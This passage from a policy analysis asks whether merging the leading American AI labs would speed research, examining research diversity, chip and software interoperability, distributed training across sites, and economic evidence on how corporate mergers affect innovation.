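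So a merger could increase variety. A lab that tries a different approach helps everyone by providing a backup if the popular one fails, but in a winner-takes-all race it gets no reward for that. Dasgupta and Maskin also find that rivals often take bigger risks than is best for society, because a lab that might lose anyway has little to lose from a risky project. Competing AI labs may therefore choose projects that are too similar and too risky.

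Dasgupta and Maskin's comparison favours the merged project more than it should, because it measures the market against an ideal choice of projects. They don't model managers who misjudge ideas or defend ones they have already approved, the problems Sah and Stiglitz study. Dasgupta and Maskin also keep the number of teams the same, while a real merger could end with fewer.

Commercial pressure can narrow research more directly. All the leading labs sell programming tools, because companies pay well for them, and all compare their models on many of the same benchmarks. Research with no likely customers does worse. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, partly because robots produced too little training data, and later returned to the field. A public project could have paid for robotics throughout. But Google continued its robotics research, so the industry did not abandon the field when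 OpenAI left.

### Bets that other labs passed up

Several ideas about language models that one lab rejected or neglected became important elsewhere. In 2018 OpenAI used Google's Transformer design to train the first GPT model to predict the next token, while Google had more success with BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. OpenAI kept enlarging its models, and by 2020 GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing just a few examples. Google had the chips and expertise to build such a model first. David Luan, who worked at both companies, later explained that Google gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, so anyone who wanted to do a huge training run had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

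Supporters and critics of a merger can both cite this history. A merged project that had followed Google's priorities in 2018 would probably have reached GPT-3 later. But Google's difficulty was spreading its chips over too many projects, and OpenAI succeeded because a few people could decide to concentrate theirs. Separate labs could try two ways of allocating compute at the same time, and the results showed which worked better for this problem.

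Google hesitated again over chatbots. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 after Google declined to release the chatbot they had built, and they founded Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. He and De Freitas had been able to pursue their idea because Google was not the only place to develop it. Their disagreement with Google, however, was more about releasing a product than about how to do research.

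The clearest technical case is the mixture-of-experts model, which divides parts of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves computation but makes training harder to keep stable. Meta considered the design for Llama 3 in 2024 and rejected it for that reason. DeepSeek used it for V3, which it released that December. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and DeepSeek reported that its base model did better than Meta's on most benchmarks. Better data and other improvements account for some of the difference. Meta switched to mixtures of experts in April 2025 with Llama 4, which suggests it had changed its mind.

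People easily remember the rejected ideas that later worked and forget the many that deserved rejection. Nobody has counted how often a second lab rescued a good idea, or how much compute the industry wasted on bad ones. But the cases do show that capable managers at well-funded labs have misjudged important methods, and that another lab corrected the mistake within a year or two.

Some less popular approaches to AI have yet to be proven or ruled out. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, which he thinks is a more promising approach than larger language models. Sutskever's company is also looking beyond plain scaling. A merger of the five big American labs would not include LeCun's or Sutskever's company, so it would not remove every independent line of research. But both companies have far less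 compute than the big labs, and a national project that took most of the country's chips could leave them with even less.

### How alike are the labs' methods now?

Openly released models show that rival labs have settled on much the same basic design. In July 2025 Sebastian Raschka compared the architectures of leading open models and noted how similar they still were to GPT-2, from 2019. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released that month, closely followed the design of DeepSeek's V3. In August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and they too were mixture-of-experts Transformers.

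More variety remains in the details. Chinese labs have copied each other quickly but still made different choices about attention, which takes a lot of compute when a model has to handle long texts. MiniMax used a form that needs less compute in a model of June 2025, then went back to the standard kind in October because the other form did worse on complicated reasoning at a larger scale. In February 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's five-month-old method for skipping less relevant parts of a text, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 combined standard attention with an alternative that needs less compute.

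The models' mistakes are similar too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Similar training data could explain this, so it is only indirect evidence about the companies' research methods.

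None of this shows what the leading American labs are trying in private. Architecture is the easiest part of a model to compare and perhaps the least distinctive, since most of the labs' secrets concern data, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. But the labs have similar products and data, and staff often move between them, so they are probably not pursuing five independent research programmes.

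In the earlier example, five labs have a 44 percent chance of solving a problem if the correlation between their approaches is about 0.5. A merged project would do slightly better, at 49 percent, if it kept three independent approaches and gave each enough compute. With a correlation of 0.75, it would need only two. But if it put everything into one approach, its chance would fall to 20 percent, and no plausible correlation makes that a good choice for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. How often such problems arise matters as much as the correlation. If progress over the next few years comes mainly from scaling up known methods, a merged project could drop most of its alternatives and lose little until those methods stopped working.

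## Can the labs' chips and code be made to work together?

A merged project would have to run on hardware that the labs never meant to share. The chips come from several makers and are spread across data centres around the country, and each lab has spent years tuning its programs to its own equipment. The earlier estimate of a pool with 3.5 times OpenAI's compute doesn't account for these differences, because it counts every chip at its rated speed.

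### Different chips, networks and compilers

OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI use mostly Nvidia GPUs, while Google DeepMind uses Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Anthropic uses both, as well as Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus alone were equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. By Epoch's median estimates for each lab, the three labs that mostly use Nvidia chips had 55 percent of the pooled compute. If a merged project could use only those three labs' chips effectively, it would have 1.9 times OpenAI's compute instead of 3.5 times.

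Epoch AI warns that chips with the same H100e rating can also differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability, though the conversion works better for training than for other uses.

Each chip family has its own network and its own compiler, the program that turns a lab's code into instructions for the chip. SemiAnalysis explains that Trainium chips and TPUs connect directly to their neighbours in a grid that wraps around at the edges, while Nvidia's chips send data through switches. Chips running a mixture-of-experts model constantly send data to many other chips. On a grid, much of that data has to pass through chips in between, so engineers have to plan the model's layout around it.

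Labs also write kernels, short low-level routines that perform the most common calculations as fast as a particular chip allows. Nvidia's chips have an advantage here because the company has been extending CUDA, its programming software, since 2006, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment*. A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU is of little use on a TPU, and engineers often have to retune it even for the next Nvidia GPU.

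Chips from the same maker can be hard to combine too. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, contains several generations of Nvidia GPUs, and Tom's Hardware reported that this mix made it inefficient for training Grok. The company had trained earlier versions of Grok there, but when all the chips in a run have to finish each step together, the faster ones wait for the slowest.

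### Moving a training program to another kind of chip

Labs rarely publish how they move programs between chips, but Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) document a small port in detail in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*. They trained Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits. They adapted a working program for two Nvidia H100s to run on four TPU chips. Both versions trained only a small set of added weights, which takes far less compute than training the whole model.

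The engineers first had to specify how to divide the model among the chips. One part of Gemma's attention mechanism has only four units, so the engineers could not split each layer more than four ways, however many chips they used. The TPU version of the model also fused two weight matrices that the GPU version kept separate, and it gave others new names. A library then applied the instructions for dividing the original weights to the added ones, which had a different shape, so the engineers had to write a correction to stop the program from failing.

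The team next had to adapt to the TPU compiler, which translates a whole training step in advance, whereas the GPU version ran operations one after another. Compiling took three to eight minutes at the start, and the compiler would have had to start again if the shape of the data had changed later. The team also rebuilt the program that supplied the training text, because the TPU software did not mark which parts of a conversation were answers. Finally, they wrote a converter to return the trained weights to a standard format, because nobody had made one.

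The TPU version finished in 3.3 hours, compared with 5.4 for the GPU version, and cost less than half as much. But it used four chips instead of two, and the GPU version ran without a compiler to avoid compatibility problems. The TPU-trained model passed 64 percent of the Verilog tests on the first attempt, compared with 70 percent for the GPU-trained model. With only 156 problems, chance could explain some of the gap. But the port also changed what the model learned from, since the TPU version used only the answers while the GPU version used the questions as well.

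A frontier lab's training program is harder to move to different chips because it divides a model among tens of thousands of them, saves the model's state regularly and restarts after failures, all in ways that depend on the hardware. Engineers would rewrite the kernels, train the same small model on the old and new systems, and check that the loss falls the same way on both. They would then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because some faults appear only at those sizes.

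Speed is also hard to recover. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips ran at 21 percent of their peak speed after optimisation, or 18 percent counting slow restarts. A newly ported program would probably start lower, because nobody would have had time to tune it.

If OpenAI's program ran at its usual efficiency on OpenAI's own chips but only 70 percent as well on the other labs' chips, the pool would have 2.8 times OpenAI's usable compute instead of 3.5 times. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that would cut the head start from six months to about five. At half the usual efficiency on the other labs' chips, the head start would be about four months. The loss would shrink as engineers improved the port, and the project could avoid it by leaving each lab's program on the chips it was written for.

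### Which work needs tight links?

Moving everything to one program matters most for a single huge training run, because all its chips have to work on the same model. Most other work can stay on separate clusters, even if those clusters use different kinds of chip.

| Kind of work | Communication it needs | Could it use separate clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| One large pre-training run | Constant, among all the chips | Only with fast links or special methods |
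| Many small experiments | Constant within each experiment, none between them | Yes |
| Synthetic data and serving customers | Constant within each copy of the model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Constant where the model trains, occasional elsewhere | Mostly |

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips runs the model as it attempts tasks, and another uses the scored attempts to update the model. The two groups can be far apart, as long as the first receives new weights now and then. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. If each set of attempts takes half an hour, the delay hardly matters. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using computers around the world to produce the attempts.

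Beam's developers note that reinforcement learning can only go as fast as finished attempts reach the chips that update the model. If attempts are scarce, extra chips can help by making more of them, even if those chips are in another state and come from another maker. But different chips round numbers differently, so the model that makes the attempts and the one that learns from them may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers found in 2025 that such mismatches can make training unstable, and proposed corrections.

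Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that a merged project could use most of its pool without joining the clusters. Some of the other nine-tenths went on large experiments, which also need tightly linked chips, but few would need more chips than one site has. The project would have to make sure results from different clusters were comparable, because an apparent 1 percent improvement might come from the chip instead of the idea being tested.

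Anthropic already switches chips between serving customers and training models. Its million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier are spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of them serve customers, but Anthropic uses some for training in the evening and pauses the training runs when demand rises during the day.

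### Training across distant sites

A merged project could not use all its chips for one training run at a single site. The five-lab pool would need about 6.7 gigawatts at OpenAI's end-2025 ratio of power to compute. In a study of the limits on AI scaling, Epoch AI expected single campuses to reach one to five gigawatts by 2030.

Distance makes some ways of dividing the work impractical. In the earlier example, a model with one trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens in 35 days. If it processes 60 million tokens before each update of its parameters, the run has about 333,000 steps of nine seconds each. Labs often split every layer of a large model among several chips, which then exchange results about four times per layer in each step, or 400 times for a model with 100 layers. Light in a fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to travel between the two coasts of the United States, so splitting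 layers between chips on opposite coasts would add about eight seconds to each nine-second step.

Sites therefore keep complete copies of the model and train each on different text. At the end of every step they average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of the gradients is 16 trillion bits. Sending it within nine seconds takes a link of about 1.8 terabits per second, while a link of 5 gigabits per second would need 53 minutes. A rich project could build the faster link. Epoch expected that, on existing trends, data centres would have 4 to 20 petabits per second between them, enough for training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ operations or more. It considered electricity the bigger problem. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

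Another solution is to communicate less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy for many steps without talking to the others. It then sends the total change in its parameters to a coordinator, which calculates

average change = (1 / M) × sum over M sites of (parameters before − parameters after)

The coordinator updates the shared model using this average and some momentum from earlier updates, then sends the updated model back. The original version communicated once every 500 steps, but its largest model had only 400 million parameters.

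*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets sites train a model together without waiting for each other. Each group of chips sends one twenty-fourth of its model at every step while it continues training. The coordinator combines whatever arrives in time and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Results were also similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

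The method may matter even more for reliability. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole run, so larger runs lose more time. Douillard and colleagues simulated this, assuming each chip fails once a year. Going from 300,000 chips to 1.2 million reduced the share of time spent on useful work from 80 to 58 percent, so four times the chips did only 2.9 times the work. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the share fell from 96 to 88 percent, and four times the chips did 3.7 times the work. Real chips may fail less often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one per chip every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would lose about as much time as 200,000 would in the simulation.

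Mixed hardware also worked reasonably well. The team combined two kinds of TPU, one up to 18 percent slower than the other, and deliberately varied their speeds further. Letting the groups of chips run without waiting for each other raised the share of time they spent on useful work from 84 to 100 percent, and the model scored about the same. But both kinds of chip came from Google and used the same compiler, so the test is weak evidence of how well TPUs would work with Nvidia GPUs. The model was also small, with 2 billion parameters.

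Tests of training across distant sites have used larger models, but these are still far smaller than frontier models. Photon, an earlier system, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters at up to five sites on different continents, each with no more than two H100s, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). The chips training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, were busy 96 percent of the time when all of them were in the United States and 83 percent when they were on three continents. Google's new method trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and matched ordinary training on standard benchmarks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

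A larger test, Covenant-72B, ended in early 2026. Volunteers around the world trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. The organisers report that it performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute. But the largest run known in mid-2025 used about 800 times as much compute. DiLoCo and its successors have so far worked better as models grew, but a lab would be taking a considerable risk if it first tried them on a run costing billions of dollars.

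The newest versions still involve trade-offs. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies at different sites differ slightly, which reduces the time chips spend waiting but can make training unstable if the copies differ too much. The exchanges between copies may also slow down answers to customers when a cluster trains and serves at the same time. A merged project would often have this problem, since so many of its chips would be serving customers. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes delaying an exchange until measurements indicate that it will not affect those answers.

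### Limits that more chips do not remove

Even if sites could communicate instantly, pooling chips would not make a training run proportionally faster. Extra chips let the model process a larger batch of tokens before each update in the same amount of time. At first, this substantially reduces the number of updates needed, because averaging over more text gives a more accurate gradient. Once the gradient is accurate enough, enlarging the batch does little to reduce the number of updates.

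OpenAI researchers proposed a simple formula for this in 2018:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch size)

The critical batch is roughly the size at which further increases stop being worthwhile. The table applies the formula to a project that trains the same model with 3.5 times as many chips and a batch 3.5 times as large.

| Batch size before the merger, compared with the critical batch | How much faster the run finishes | Compute used for the same result |
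|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.9 times | 1.2 times |
| Half | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Equal | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |

Labs do not publish how close their training runs are to the critical batch size. But pooling looks more useful for training a bigger model in the same time than for finishing the same model sooner, because the useful batch size grows as a model gets better. Epoch estimated that delays in passing data through the model would limit training runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations with current systems. The five-lab pool of December 2025 could have performed about 4 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 1/75 of the lower limit.

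It also wouldn't make sense to spend years on a single training run with the pooled chips. A lab that starts training earlier gets more computing time before a given release date, but has to use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, the best run length is 1 / g years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach this limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029.

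After that, labs can make their runs bigger only by using more or better chips, so pooling chips becomes somewhat more attractive. But a merger that sped up algorithmic progress would also shorten the best length for a run. If algorithms improve 4.5-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, that length falls to less than seven months.

Before a final run, researchers do test runs of increasing size, which also take time because they have to be done in order. Suppose a lab takes a year to produce a model, including three months for the final run. If pooling cut the final run to one month and changed nothing else, the lab would finish only two months sooner.

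### One codebase, several or a new one

Compute would be easier to share than software. jhallard thinks a competing lab would immediately know how to use another's GPUs, but expects more trouble with improvements that depend on a particular model design. A method that stabilises one lab's mixture-of-experts model may not help another lab's model if that model uses a different form of attention. The project also couldn't simply combine the labs' best models into one, because their parameters are arranged differently and have different meanings.

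The data would need conversion too. Each lab uses its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so one lab's model can't use another lab's tokenized files. The project could tokenize the original text again, which is tedious but not difficult. A subtler problem is that the labs may use different prompts and tools to measure programming ability. Their scores might then not be comparable, and managers would have trouble judging whose method was better.

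The quickest solution would be to choose one lab's software and have everyone else learn it. The other labs would lose tools they know well, along with any improvements nobody had time to transfer. Suppose four-fifths of the researchers worked at half their usual speed for six months while learning the new system. With the earlier growth model's guessed exponents, research would be about 12 percent slower during that time, a loss of less than a month of progress. If the slow start also left 40 percent of the chips idle, matching the share of research labor lost, the loss would be about six weeks. These figures assume that the chosen software works well on all the labs' chips.

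Keeping several systems would avoid this disruption, but the project would have to adapt every useful discovery to each of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of faults in Claude that August and September, describes the extra work of running models on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Each platform needs its own optimisations, and engineers have to check any infrastructure change on all of them.

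The hardest fault to explain was in the TPU compiler. Claude calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits. Parts of the system then gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had found the problem in December 2024 and worked around it. When engineers replaced the workaround in late August 2025, they exposed a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. This bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and could vanish with debugging tools on. Anthropic's usual tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovered from its mistakes. The company did not undo the change for one affected model until 12 September, more than two weeks after making it.

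A merged project could instead write one new system for all its chips. It might end up with the best software, but it would have to maintain the old systems until the new one was ready, and by then researchers might have moved on to a different model design. ICL, a British computer maker formed by a merger in 1968, chose to develop a new range rather than continue its predecessors' incompatible ones. A merged lab would probably do better to start with whichever existing system supported the most chips. Some labs' tools already overlap. xAI used Google's JAX software to train Grok on Nvidia GPUs, and PyTorch, which began at Meta, can also run on Google's TPUs.

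### Anthropic's shared pool

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that one organisation can use very different chips. It now runs on four chip families, having added AMD's GPUs, and its stock-market filing describes them as a "single, fungible pool", according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. Software assigns each job to the chips that suit it best. A merged project that included Anthropic's staff and software would not have to solve this problem from scratch.

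The filing adds that this flexibility "took years and significant investment to build". Semafor reports that Amazon gave Anthropic a first-generation Trainium chip to try soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, and that an Anthropic employee found a flaw in its compiler by the end of the weekend. Anthropic still trained early versions of Claude only on Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by Mint, thinks that switching chips is especially hard for training and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it. All five labs in the merger would be among those companies.

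A lab that can run its work on several kinds of chip may still be unable to use them all in one training run. Anthropic can keep all its chips busy by training a model on TPUs while serving customers on Trainium, but it has not shown that it can combine different chip families in a single frontier run.

A lab can very quickly take over chips that its software already runs on. Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site's chips by 1 June. Claude already ran on Nvidia chips, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* reports that Anthropic said the new ones would serve its Pro and Max subscribers. A merged project could probably make many of its Nvidia clusters available to all the labs within weeks. Moving OpenAI's main training program to Google's TPUs would take much more work.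 OpenAI may do some of that work without a merger, since it reportedly plans to buy chips from Google.

### Could AI do the porting?

With coding agents, porting software takes less work than it did when Anthropic began using several kinds of chip. Anthropic owns Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and in 2026 Bun's developers used agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun was well suited to this because it has many tests, which agents could use to find and fix errors in their translations without asking a person each time.

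Agents can also tune low-level code. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important kernel 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of engineers' work to days of automated experiments. A merged project with thousands of kernels to rewrite could give each one to an agent and measure how fast the new version runs.

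Much of a training program is harder to test than a JavaScript function, whose wrong answers are obvious at once. A small error in how the program rounds numbers or selects training text may show up only as a slightly worse model several weeks later. Agents can translate the code in days and still leave engineers with long comparisons to run on both kinds of chip. Those comparisons use compute and have to go from small models to large ones, so AI shortens the time spent writing code much more than the time spent testing it.

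## What happened to research when other companies merged?

Companies in research-heavy industries have merged for decades, and economists have studied the research they produced afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from drug companies, which merge often and patent nearly everything they find. These mergers are the closest thing to a test of whether one large research organisation gets more from the same people and money than several smaller ones.

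The test is imperfect because companies do not merge at random. A drug company whose patents are about to expire and laboratories have found little may buy a rival for its products. If the buyer's research output then falls, the decline may have started before the merger. Ornaghi found in *Mergers and Innovation* that drug companies are also more likely to merge when their technologies and products are related, so merged companies may work in different fields from the rest. Economists compare each merged company with similar independent ones, but they can match them only on characteristics they observe.

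Patent counts are a rough measure of research too. Suppose two companies would each patent their own version of a blood-pressure drug. If they merge and patent only one, the count halves, though patients may lose little. Drug companies also apply for patents before they test a compound on people, and most compounds fail. Patent counts would be an even rougher measure for AI labs, which protect their methods mainly through secrecy.

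### Large drug companies

In *Mergers and innovation in big pharma*, Ornaghi (2009) compared drug companies that merged between 1988 and 2004 with others that stayed independent. He used propensity-score matching, which meant comparing the merged companies with independent ones that a statistical model estimated were about equally likely to merge. The merged companies did worse on average.

In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) applied a similar method to drug mergers in Europe. They subtracted the change in patenting at matched companies from the change at merged companies, which removes any constant difference between the two groups. Patenting and research spending fell substantially at both the merged companies and their rivals.

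Two later papers, each by at least one of the original authors, disagree on the size of these effects: Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation*, and Haucap and Stiebale (2023), *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, a literature review.

| Original study | Mergers studied | Fall in patents and research spending, according to Ornaghi and Cassi | The same, according to Haucap and Stiebale |
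|---|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi | 27 | Patents 10–20%, spending 5–10% | Patents over 25%, spending about 6% |
| Haucap and colleagues | 65 | Patents 30%, spending about 20% | Patents over 40% |

The disagreement probably arises because the original studies contain several estimates for different periods and comparison groups, but even the lowest estimate is a noticeable loss.

Part of the loss comes from smaller budgets, which a merged AI project with public money could avoid. For such a project, the more relevant figure is patents per dollar, which falls by about 12 percent if patents fall by 30 percent and spending by 20 percent. But Ornaghi and Cassi warn against treating this figure as a measure of productivity, because research spending includes clinical trials, which cost far more than the early work that leads to patents.

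Some of the missing patents may have been duplicates. In the European data, the decline came mainly from fields where both companies had held patents before merging, which is consistent with managers closing overlapping projects. But Haucap and Stiebale report that patenting by the merged companies' rivals also fell, by about 25 percent within four years, and ending duplication inside one company can't explain that. Weaker competition could be the cause, though companies may also have merged in fields where discoveries were already becoming rarer.

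Findings on mergers outside the drug industry vary more. In a review funded by the European Commission, Haucap and Stiebale conclude that the great majority of studies of mergers between competitors find large negative effects on innovation. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025), published by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, calls even the drug-industry evidence limited and mixed. Neither source is entirely disinterested, since the Commission polices mergers and Cornerstone works for companies involved in merger cases.

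### Completed and abandoned mergers

In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) tried to get around the selection problem by comparing completed mergers with mergers that fell through. He used news reports to identify friendly mergers that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the 1987 stock-market crash. The targets of these failed mergers had also attracted a buyer and agreed to a merger, so they should resemble the acquired companies more closely than a company that had never been for sale would.

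He measured the novelty of a company's research by the average number of later patents that cited each of its patents. After a merger, novelty fell by about 60 percent compared with companies whose planned mergers were never completed. The drop occurred only when the buyer was a conglomerate in other lines of business, not when it was in the target's own industry.

Seru attributes the drop to the way conglomerates divide money among their divisions. Researchers know more about a novel project than senior managers do, and they have reason to exaggerate its prospects if those managers might move their budget elsewhere. Senior managers learn to distrust such claims and fund safer work. The drop was largest when the buyer already shifted a lot of money between divisions. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let divisions control their own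 research budgets.

The result arose because the average inventor's patents received less than half as many citations after a merger as before, not because inventors left. Many did leave, but about as many left when a planned merger fell through. The companies' profits and market value did not suffer, perhaps because buyers moved some of their research into joint ventures and alliances with outside firms.

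Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with failed mergers and also found that acquired companies became less innovative. But research productivity rose after mergers in their data, and conglomerates produced more innovation than specialised companies while spending less on research. Conglomerates did best when their divisions used related technology or when a senior executive coordinated their research.

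The five AI labs are in the same business and use closely related methods, so a merger between them looks more like the kind that did no harm in Seru's study. That is encouraging, but it rests on one comparison, and Haucap and Stiebale know of no other study of how mergers between competitors affect the novelty of research. The management of a merged AI project could also move chips between teams at any time. Supporters consider this flexibility an advantage, but Seru blames this kind of flexibility for the damage that other mergers did.

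### Who leaves and who stays

Staff often leave soon after a takeover. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census records to compare employees of acquired technology start-ups with regular hires at the same kind of company. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33 percent of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12 percent of regular hires with similar skills and experience. Kim's explanation is that regular hires chose their new employer, while most acquired workers had no say in the deal.

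The difference of 21 percentage points is the better guide to a takeover's effect, because some people would have left anyway. It may still overstate how many people an established lab would lose, since people who join start-ups often want to work somewhere small. But other studies that Ornaghi and Cassi cite find that acquisitions raise turnover most among senior, educated and highly paid employees, and most AI researchers fit that description.

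Ornaghi and Cassi followed inventors through 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. They reconstructed careers from European patents, which name both the inventor and the employer. An acquisition made inventors 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move to another company and 8 to 17.5 points more likely to stop patenting. Someone who stopped patenting may have retired, become a manager or kept working without finding anything new.

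Buyers failed to keep their best people. The most productive fifth of inventors are normally much less likely than others to stop patenting, but during an acquisition they were as likely as the others to stop.

The study then matched each inventor with others who had the same record but whose employer had not been acquired. The last column of the table compares the two groups' patents in the five years after the acquisition.

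| What the inventor did after the acquisition | Patents in the next five years | Patents by matched inventors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 4.43 | 4.54 | −2% |
| Stayed but did not work with them | 1.66 | 3.73 | −55% |
| Moved to another company | 1.51 | 3.72 | −59% |

Taken together, the inventors who stayed produced 23 percent fewer patents in those five years. (Ornaghi and Cassi give the loss as 11 percent, because they divide it by the patents from the five years before the acquisition as well as the five years after.)

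The first row offers the strongest support for a merger. More than half of the inventors who stayed patented something with the buyer's inventors, and the output of those who did barely fell. However, they had also been more productive before the acquisition, and managers may have given the promising projects to people they already rated highly. The table therefore cannot show that putting everyone on a joint team would have prevented the loss. Supporters of a merged project also hope that collaboration will increase output, and it did not do so here.

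Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, also found that acquired inventors produced less than inventors at companies that stayed independent, and that their output converged with that of the buyer's own inventors. Weaker incentives explain why they produced less than inventors at independent companies. A start-up's engineers may own a good part of it and share directly in its success, while in a large company the same invention hardly affects their pay.

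The acquired inventors did better if their company was large compared with the buyer, the two companies had similar routines, and their skills overlapped moderately. Companies with no overlap would have trouble understanding each other's work, and those with complete overlap would have little to teach each other. AI labs meet the size condition, and their skills probably overlap more than moderately. Their routines differ more than their skills do, from the chips they use to how freely researchers choose their projects.

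Other work suggests that acquired researchers gradually adapt to the buyer. In *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, Bena, Erel and colleagues compared the texts of patents by the same lead inventors before and after mergers. The acquired inventors' patents became 29 to 47 percent more specific to the technology of the buyer's inventors. This makes the merged company work better but reduces the variety that separate companies would have provided.

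### Projects that buyers close

Companies sometimes buy a competitor's project to stop it. In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for similar cases among more than 16,000 drug projects that began at over 4,000 companies. They could follow each project before and after it changed hands. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, or was developing one, that treated the same kind of disease in the same way.

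After an acquisition, drug projects that competed with one of the buyer's own drugs were 23 percent less likely to continue than projects that didn't. Most of the difference came from projects that the buyer ended at once. The drop was concentrated where there were few other competing drugs and the buyer's own patent had many years left, because a new rival would have cost the buyer the most there. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their data were meant to eliminate a competitor.

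They also considered whether buyers closed weak projects and put the scientists or technology to better use, but they found no sign that the buyers' later drugs drew on the technology. Only 22 percent of the inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those inventors did not become more productive. Ornaghi and Cassi think it is improbable that the other 78 percent left, and suspect that the figure comes from an unusual group of inventors. Their doubt does not affect the main finding, which concerns projects.

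A merged AI project would almost certainly close overlapping projects too, since ending duplication is one of its purposes. A government-owned project would have no monopoly profits to protect and could choose what to close on technical grounds. Managers of a privately owned one would have reason both to end duplication and to protect profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had closed a research programme because it repeated another or because its success would have hurt an existing product.

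### Mergers that increased innovation

Studies across many industries are more favourable to mergers than studies of large drug mergers. According to Haucap and Stiebale, Jan Bena and Kai Li found in 2014 that innovation rose after mergers in a broad range of industries, and rose more when the companies' technologies overlapped. A later study of American manufacturers from 1980 to 2003 also found more innovation after mergers, particularly in the long run. But it did not separate mergers between competitors from those between, say, a car maker and its supplier, which remove no rival and can make it easier for the two companies to share technology.

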